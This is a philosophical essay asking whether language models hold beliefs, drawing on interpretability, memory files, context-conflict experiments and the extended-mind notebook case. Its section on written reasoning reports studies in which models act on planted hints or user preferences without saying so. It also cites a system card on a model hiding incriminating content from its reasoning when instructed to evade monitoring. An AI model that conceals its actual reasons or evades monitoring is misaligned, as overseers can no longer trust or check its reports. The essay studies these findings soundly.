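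A direction in a model's activations that represents the Golden Gate Bridge is not a belief about the bridge. Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) describes tests of truth probes, which try to read from a model's activations whether it treats a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negated statements. Knowledge editing comes closer to changing a belief, since it can make a model advise people to fly to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower. But Chalmers notes that such a model still does not name the Eiffel Tower when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called".

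### Models of people or models of text

The third condition is that psychologists offer the network as a model of cognition. Companies build language models to write, answer questions and carry out tasks, and mostly do not offer them as theories of how people think.

Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, argues that transformers would be poor theories of human thought in any case. He thinks they model a collection of text but not the human capacities that produced it. His argument concerns format, meaning how the parts of a representation are organised. A set has no order, a list puts its items in one order, and a tree or graph has more structure still. Klein takes cognitive science to have shown that human thought, including our use of language, requires more structure than a list has. He argues that a transformer's running vectors provide a list at best.

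Klein starts from what stays the same when a transformer processes text. Without added information about position, and without the rule that each token can attend only to earlier ones, a transformer ignores word order. Shuffling its input vectors shuffles its output vectors in the same way, so T(PX) = PT(X), where T is the transformer, P a shuffle and X the input. The rule about earlier tokens imposes an order. It also means that what the model computes for the first few tokens is the same whatever comes after them, which he calls substring invariance.

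The word "fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant", but a reader can tell which only from the later words. A transformer that reads from left to right cannot go back and change the vector at "fish". Klein concludes that such a transformer cannot build a sentence's grammatical tree as people do.

Klein admits that the argument is not conclusive, because a later position could carry information about the structure of everything before it, though he sees no obvious way for transformers to do this. But each later position can collect information from all the earlier ones, so the vector at "rod" could represent "fish" as a verb even though the vector at "fish" never changes. Millière and Buckner also report good evidence that language models are sensitive to more than word order. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is",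 even though "cabinet" is nearer to the verb than "keys". Models trained only on text in which subjects stood next to their verbs still made the verb agree when many words came between them. This makes the limit Klein describes less certain, though it does not show that models and people represent sentences in the same way.

Others, such as Millière and Buckner (2024) in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest that language models may be relevant to modelling parts of human cognition if researchers adequately constrain their architecture and how they learn. For example, a psychologist might train a small transformer on roughly the language a child hears. If the psychologist offered it as a model of the child's memory, it would meet the third condition, even if the same kind of network in a chatbot would not.

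An eliminativist could also appeal to long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which were widely used for language before transformers. They read a text one item at a time and learn how much earlier information to keep, so they are harder than Network A to dismiss for lacking short-term memory. If LSTM networks are good models of cognition, the eliminativist could say, cognitive science does not need folk psychology as a theory, although scholars in the humanities may keep using it as a heuristic. This position depends on the third condition, because it treats the networks as cognitive models. It also claims less than the 1990 conclusion, since beliefs could exist even if cognitive science had no use for them.

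If a transformer is not a model of human memory, we can still ask whether it has beliefs itself. If it contains no separate belief states, the 1990 premise about common sense would imply that it has no beliefs, but we could not infer from this whether people have any. We would also replace the third condition with the question of whether training has produced a system of separate states that the transformer's weights implement.

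### Listing a model's beliefs and goals

Chalmers proposes a research programme, propositional interpretability, to explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions. Ideally, researchers could produce a running list of these attitudes, which he calls a thought log. A log for a chess program might record that it aims to win, that it gives a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8, and that it therefore aims to move the queen there. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represented "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers would also need to know whether the system treated a proposition as a goal or as a fact.

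The obstacles to such a log mostly concern the first two 1990 conditions. Researchers can use causal tracing only to look for facts they have already thought of, and each fact takes a lot of computation. They must train probes on examples they already know to be true or false. Feature dictionaries do not need a prepared list of propositions, but they mostly find concepts, and Chalmers rules out a separate feature for every proposition. None of these methods offers an obvious way to identify goals.

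One way to find a proposition in a model is to look for its parts and then work out how they fit together. Chalmers describes a 2024 method that uses one probe for names, another for countries and a third for which name goes with which country. Researchers can use these probes on a model's activations to identify that the text describes Greg as living in Italy. This is closer to finding a proposition than finding the concepts "Greg" and "Italy" separately, but the method identifies what the text says, and the researchers chose in advance which kinds of proposition to look for.

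Chalmers would say that a model could have attitudes even if these methods fail. He says that a connectionist system can have propositional attitudes even if its architecture is not built around them, and he also allows for "generalised propositional attitudes", which even a thermostat may have. This amounts to rejecting the 1990 premise that attitudes must be separate states. However, one of his extensions, a "reason log", would need something like separate states, because it would link an attitude to earlier ones that played a substantial part in producing it. For Inspector Clouseau, it would have to record whether he relied on his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train. A system that violated individual efficacy might have a thought log, but it would often have no accurate reason log.

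### Boards inside a game-playing transformer

Goldstein and Levinstein defend the stronger claim that the states researchers have already found in language models' activations carry information about the world and help to cause what the models write. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

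A probe alone would not show that the model used this information. Millière and Buckner compare the problem to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond does not use that information. The researchers therefore changed Othello-GPT's activations so that they represented a different colour on a chosen square. The model's next moves changed to fit the altered board.

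Othello-GPT's activations represented the whole board, and researchers could change what they represented about one square. This weakens the 1990 objection that a network has only one activation pattern at a time, while people have many beliefs at once. The distributed pattern has a kind of functional discreteness, and each part has a meaning we can state, such as that there is a black tile on e4. This counts against the subsymbolic condition, at least for this model.

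But information about the board lasts only while the model is processing that game, so it is at most like an occurrent belief. It does not show that the weights store standing beliefs separately. Other research that Goldstein and Levinstein cite suggests that Othello-GPT chooses its moves with the help of many narrow rules. The model may therefore represent the board without reasoning about it the way a person would.

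Goldstein and Levinstein think belief also requires stable dispositions to act, so they do not conclude that language models have beliefs. Programs that use language models to write software give some evidence of such dispositions. They break a large task into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But users set these programs' goals, and small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change what a language model does. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the reply that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. If so, many short-lived agents would share a single store of facts in the fixed weights, and common sense describes no standing beliefs held in this way.

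### Whether internal evidence is enough

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for looking inside models are too fragile to identify beliefs on their own. A probe trained to detect truth might instead detect whether a statement sounds reasonable or whether experts widely believe it, since true statements often have these properties too. They allow that later work has overcome some of the early probes' failures on negated statements. But some of that work finds two directions related to truth instead of one, which makes it less clear that either corresponds to what we call belief.

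Friedman and Duede also distinguish believing a proposition from accepting it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent during a trial, and plan what she says accordingly, without believing it. Acceptance can vary with what is at stake, while belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts. An internal state that guides a model's answers could be either, and they think existing probes are too coarse to distinguish the two. They want researchers to begin with how a model behaves in many kinds of conversation, with different instructions and tools.

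Friedman and Duede's objection applies to calling a component of a transformer a belief. It does not affect whether the transformer meets the first two 1990 conditions, because a component could be separate, meaningful and causally active and still be an acceptance. Behavioral evidence also has limits, since Clouseau might behave the same way whichever of his two beliefs he used. Friedman and Duede do not reject internal methods, and behavioral and internal evidence seem most useful together.

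For example, researchers could test the component that links Tiger Woods to golf in tasks where nobody asks about his sport, such as choosing a present for him. In one version of the task, they could make a mistake more serious, and in another they could give the model good evidence that Woods had given up golf for tennis. If the component's influence changed in the first version but not in the second, it would look more like acceptance than belief. The weights do not change during a conversation, so the evidence would have to reach the model as text.

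## Text, retrieved notes and written reasoning as stores of belief

Whatever a language model's weights contain, a chatbot also works with text, and sentences are easy to separate. Suppose an assistant keeps a file of notes about Henry, and one line reads "The keys are in the refrigerator". Anyone can find, understand and delete that line without changing the rest. Someone who accepts the 1990 premises might therefore say that a language model system does have beliefs, but that they are stored outside the network.

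### How text reaches the network

A chatbot's prompt contains the user's message, the conversation so far and any instructions from the company that runs it. A program can also fetch notes from a database, a search engine or a memory file and add them to the prompt. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning becomes part of their input as they continue.

The network processes all of this text with the same mechanisms. It turns every token into a vector, and attention lets later positions collect information from it. Markers indicate which tokens came from the user, a program or the model, and training can teach the model to treat them differently. None of this text changes the weights, and the main difference between the kinds of text is how long each lasts.

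| Text | How it enters | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user or the company supplies it | Until the conversation ends or becomes too long to fit |
| Retrieved note | A program copies it into the prompt | The stored note lasts until someone changes it; the copy lasts as long as the rest of the prompt |
| Written reasoning | The model adds it one token at a time | Often only until the answer is finished |

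A memory file fits the distinction between standing and occurrent belief fairly well. The line about the keys can stay in the file for months while the assistant does other things, and a copy appears in the prompt only when a program fetches it. Both consist of the same words, which shows how a lasting state and a passing one could have the same content.

A sentence also stays partly separate inside the network. Its tokens have their own positions, and a researcher can block attention to those positions so that later positions get no information directly from them. But the vectors at the sentence's positions also carry information from earlier text, and later vectors combine information from many sentences.

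### Henry's keys in a memory file

Suppose Henry tells the assistant that he has put his keys in the refrigerator, and the assistant saves the sentence to a file. A week later he asks where they are. A program searches the file and copies the sentence into the prompt, and the model answers.

Deleting a line from a file leaves every other line the same. There is only one obvious way to delete it, whereas a fact in shared weights may be removable in several ways with different side effects. Deletion also fits Egan's point that beliefs disappear in small groups. If the file records that Henry has unplugged the phone and we delete that line, the assistant can no longer work out that nobody can reach him by phone. But if the assistant had already saved that conclusion as a separate line, it would remain, just as people often remember a conclusion after forgetting the evidence for it.

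The line can fail to affect an answer in two ways. First, the search may miss it. If Henry asks why he can't start the car, the program might fetch only his notes about the battery. This resembles his absent-minded search of the bedroom, and we could detect it from a record of what the program fetched. Second, the program may fetch the line but the network may answer without relying on it, which is harder to detect.

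Removing the line and asking the question again does not always show whether the assistant relied on it. Suppose another line says "Henry left his keys beside the milk". The assistant might answer "in the refrigerator" with or without the first line. This cannot settle which line it used originally, because the network may rely more on the second line when the first is missing. Inspector Clouseau's case raises the same problem with two beliefs instead of two lines. The sentences are separate, but whether there is a definite answer about which one the assistant used still depends on the network that processes them.

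That network is distributed, and supplied text does not seem to take a fixed route through it. Researchers identified some attention heads that seemed to promote information from the prompt ("context heads") and others that seemed to promote information from training ("memory heads"). According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), researchers later found that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two sources changes slightly. Intervening on a single head may therefore not reliably make a model follow either source.

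Requiring a separate route may be too strict. If Alice buys milk because it is on her shopping list, we can explain the purchase by that item without knowing whether her brain has a separate route for it. But we would ordinarily add that she believed she needed milk, and the 1990 argument is about that belief, not the list item.

### When supplied text contradicts training

If a system's beliefs were simply the sentences in its prompt, what it learned in training should not matter when the prompt contradicts it. Several experiments have tested such cases.

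In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) asked each model a question in several ways and kept only the answers it gave consistently. They then showed it a passage that agreed with its answer or contradicted it, either plausibly or implausibly. For a model that attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, a plausible contradiction attributed them to the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party.

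When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage it was shown agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. When told to use only the passage, the model was still influenced by its training, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower for implausible contradictions than for passages that agreed with it. The five smaller models tested were also less accurate under either instruction when the passage conflicted with their own knowledge. Many of the plausible contradictions came from real sources, for questions with more than one acceptable answer. A model that switched to the passage's answer was therefore not always adopting a falsehood, though it was still failing to follow the instruction to use its own knowledge.

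Jeripity Venkata (2026) compared instructions more directly in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. He gave five models the same false sentences, for instance about who directed a film, under two different instructions. One was to use only the document, and the other was to use the model's own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model's answer followed the false sentence.

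| Model | "Only the document" | "Your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | about 100% | 71% |

GPT-5.5 resisted the false sentences far better than GPT-5.2 had resisted the plausible passages, but the newer model may not be better at resisting false text. Jeripity Venkata used single sentences and warned the models about errors, whereas Sun and colleagues used whole passages. The models in Jeripity Venkata's study also knew the answers to only 40% to 62% of the main set of questions beforehand, so many of the false sentences contradicted a mistake or a guess.

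With no instruction about which source to trust, Claude followed the false sentence 99% of the time. When it had already given its own answer, it did so 85% of the time, and only 72% of the time for the best-known subjects. Jeripity Venkata takes this to show that giving an answer makes the model's training compete with the document. But the earlier answer was also text in the prompt, so the model may partly have been staying consistent with what it had written. It may also have been more cautious because the prompt containing its answer included a statement that a new source disagreed. The lower rate for the best-known subjects suggests that training mattered too.

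### Quoted, supposed and rejected sentences

When a model follows a false sentence because we told it to use only the document, it may just be reporting the document's contents. When we changed the instruction but left the sentence in the prompt, the sentence had almost no effect on GPT-5.5's answers. So a sentence's presence in the prompt is not enough for the model to believe it. The sentence might be something the user quoted, a line from a story, a claim the model should refute, or a supposition. In an example from Chalmers, someone supposes that it is raining and concludes that the match will be cancelled if it is, without having to believe that it is raining.

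Symbolic theories of the mind face the same objection, because a program might store a sentence as a belief, as a supposition or merely as something to consider. The usual answer is that a stored sentence is a belief if the program uses it as one, which philosophers sometimes call having the sentence in the "belief box". An engineer could similarly give the assistant separate files headed "Facts" and "Suppositions". A symbolic program's rules can guarantee that each file has the right effects, but in the assistant the headings are just more text, and their effects depend on the network's training. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that some models would follow such headings much more reliably than others.

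In a transformer, later words cannot change the vectors at earlier ones, as in Klein's example of "fish". Suppose Henry types "The keys are in the refrigerator" and then "Only joking". Any sign that the model rejects his claim has to be at positions after the first sentence, so we could not tell whether it believed him by examining that sentence alone, either as text or as vectors.

Millière and Buckner describe four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed for belief-like states in language models. The states should be accurate, cohere with one another, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and guide what the model writes. A memory file easily meets the third condition, since we can read every line in the same way. It does less well on coherence. The file might still contain "The keys are on the hook" from May alongside a June line giving their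 new location, and a search might fetch the older line. People who learn that their keys have moved normally stop believing that the keys are in the old place, but the file will keep both lines unless the assistant or someone else removes one.

We could test whether an assistant treats the line "Henry's keys are in the refrigerator" as true by giving it tasks where nobody asks about the keys. If Henry says he is about to pay someone to take the refrigerator away, the assistant should tell him to get his keys out first, unless the line comes from a file of ideas for his short story. It should also change the line when Henry says he has moved the keys.

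If an assistant passed many tests like these, we could reasonably say that the line is a belief because of how the assistant uses the file. The network's tendency to rely on the file would be the same for every line, but we could still remove each line separately. The assistant could gain and lose beliefs about Henry one at a time, even if its network stored everything else inseparably.

### Whether written reasoning names what changed the answer

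Written reasoning looks even more like a series of beliefs, because the model produces the sentences itself and then uses them. Chalmers notes that these sentences are already interpreted, since they are in ordinary language. A sentence can be a step that later steps depend on, such as "17 × 3 = 51" in a longer calculation, and it can also be evidence of why the model gave its answer. It might work as a step without explaining the answer completely or accurately.

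Researchers often test the explanations by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that favors a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether the hint appears in its written reasoning. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 498 questions and 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The hints included a claim that a Stanford professor favored the answer and a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation.

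The models switched 10,276 answers when given the written hints. Using another model as judge, Young found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A different judging method gave 82.6%. The models acknowledged hints from supposedly unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged hints about their own earlier answers only 35.5% of the time. Some answers may have switched for other reasons, since almost any change to a prompt can affect what a model writes.

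Earlier research reported much lower rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests this is because his hints were more explicit and his judge more generous. The rate therefore depends a lot on the hint and on what counts as acknowledging it.

In a rougher keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, reports that the reasoning and the final answer diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. A user who saw only the answer would often not know that the hint had played a part.

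*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026), a study of retrieved notes, bears more directly on Henry's assistant. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as their political views, and then asked a question to which those preferences might be relevant. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. The same evidence, word for word, was placed either in the user's message or in material that a tool appeared to have fetched.

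Between 43% and 58% of answers agreed with the user's preference, depending on where the evidence appeared and how directly it stated the preference. Gema and colleagues then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference. They counted how often an answer followed the preference without such a record:

Unrecorded following = share of answers that follow × (1 − share of those with a record)

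For example, if half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference without the reasoning recording it. On all 15 models, this figure was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for fetched material than for the user's message. Asking the models to say where their information came from narrowed the gap on seven models but widened it on four. Gema and colleagues mostly limited the count to cases where the model had taken no firm position without the evidence, but some answers may still have agreed with the preference by chance.

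If Henry's assistant behaves like these models, we should not rely on its reasoning to find out which notes it used, and that reasoning may be even less reliable about notes than about what Henry types. The newest models may be no easier to check this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better able to control what it writes there. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring.

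Written reasoning may affect a model's answer even if it never mentions the hint that changed that answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers several ways in which an unmentioned hint could change an answer, including a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. To distinguish them, it proposes having the model continue many times from different points in its reasoning. Suppose a model chooses B 20% of the time without a hint and 60% with one. We take reasoning that it wrote with the hint but that never mentions it, remove the hint from the prompt, and have the model finish from there. If it now chooses B 55% of the time, most of the hint's effect is in the written sentences. If it chooses B only 25% of the time, the hint was mostly affecting the answer in some other way.

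Mentioning a hint doesn't show that the model used it either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a hint may come up only at the end of the reasoning, when the model compares it with an answer it has already reached.

These studies make it harder to read a model's beliefs from its reasoning, but they don't count against treating text as a store of separate causes. A planted hint is a sentence with a meaning, and researchers can remove it on its own. Removing it often changes the answer, though the model's reasoning doesn't mention the hint's effect. People also act on one consideration and cite another, and we don't ordinarily conclude that the first wasn't a belief.

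### The notebook example

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's beliefs can be partly outside their head. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes important information in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address in the notebook, while Inga recalls it from memory. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

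Clark and Chalmers counted written information as a person's belief only if it meets certain conditions. Otto's notebook is always with him, he can easily consult it, and he automatically trusts what it says. They also suggested that he may need to have accepted the information in the past. A memory file that a program loads into every conversation meets the first two conditions better than a large database that it searches now and then. It is less certain that the assistant automatically trusts the file, as the experiments with contradictory text suggest. Requiring past acceptance would exclude a line that a stranger had slipped into the file, although the assistant might act on it just as readily.

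The comparison with Otto is weakest on background knowledge, which is what matters most to the 1990 argument. Otto already has many beliefs about museums and streets when he opens his notebook. To use the line about Henry's keys, the assistant needs the kind of background knowledge that Ramsey and colleagues also require, and its weights hold that knowledge. If the weights contain no beliefs, the assistant believes that the keys are in the refrigerator but has no beliefs about refrigerators. We could add "Refrigerators keep food cold" to the file, but the assistant would need to know something about food and cold to use that line, and so on.

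A defender could say that the background does not have to consist of beliefs, and that perhaps the network only needs to use the word "refrigerator" properly. The line could then be a belief, but the assistant would have only the few beliefs that someone had written down, and most of what it seems to know would not be belief. Similarly, the notebook example does little to defend human belief against the 1990 argument, because most of us have never written down that dogs have fur.

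It is also unclear whose belief the line would be. If Henry always relies on the assistant, the file might count as part of his memory by Clark and Chalmers's reasoning, just as the notebook is part of Otto's. Henry could then wake from his nap with no idea where his keys were and still believe they were in the refrigerator. Most people would probably say he had forgotten but could look it up.

### Opinions and embodied systems

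Daniel Dennett's distinction between belief and opinion in *How to Change Your Mind* (1978) may describe written sentences better. Beliefs guide behavior and can be more or less strong. An opinion is a commitment to the truth of a particular sentence, more like a bet on it, so only language users have opinions. A dog can believe that its dinner is ready, but it cannot have an opinion in this sense. Someone might sincerely hold the opinion that flying is safe and still behave on a plane as though it were not.

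Opinions would be separate from one another because sentences are. Some of the 1990 examples may therefore be about opinions. Clouseau, for instance, could easily put into words his conclusion that the butler is lying and his reasons for it. If common sense expects only opinions to be separate, a distributed memory might contain beliefs, and language might supply the separate states. This would not explain every example, since Henry can walk to the refrigerator for his keys without saying anything to himself.

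A model's written reasoning could contain opinions in this sense while the weights and the rest of the prompt also influence what it does. The hint studies would then have found a gap between what models say and what guides their answers, much like the nervous passenger's. But a model can also write a sentence for a character in a play, and we can't tell from the sentence alone whether the model is committed to it. To find out, we would have to check whether the model defends the sentence, acts on it in other tasks and withdraws it when the evidence changes.

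Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, puts more weight on what the whole system can do. He says that a language model is, strictly speaking, only a function from a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next one. It does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, so he finds it misleading to speak of its beliefs. A chatbot at least has behavior, and saying that it "thinks" something can help us make sense of the conversation. But a simple chatbot cannot look at a pot to check whether it is full of water.

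Shanahan thinks talk of belief becomes more appropriate as we add images, tools such as web search, and finally a robotic or virtual body to a language model. Each addition makes the model more like the creatures we first used the word "belief" for, which change their behavior when they find things out. His claim is about how we should use words, and he denies that his earlier work meant to reduce these systems to next-token predictors.

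A memory file alone would give us little reason to say that Henry's assistant believes his keys are in the refrigerator, because the assistant could go on repeating the line long after he had taken them out. A household robot could open the refrigerator, see that the keys were gone, change the line and search the kitchen. Its behavior would give us a much better reason to say that it had believed the keys were in the refrigerator. But on Shanahan's view, we would have the same reason if the robot had stored their location in distributed weights, as long as it changed what it did when it found the keys gone.
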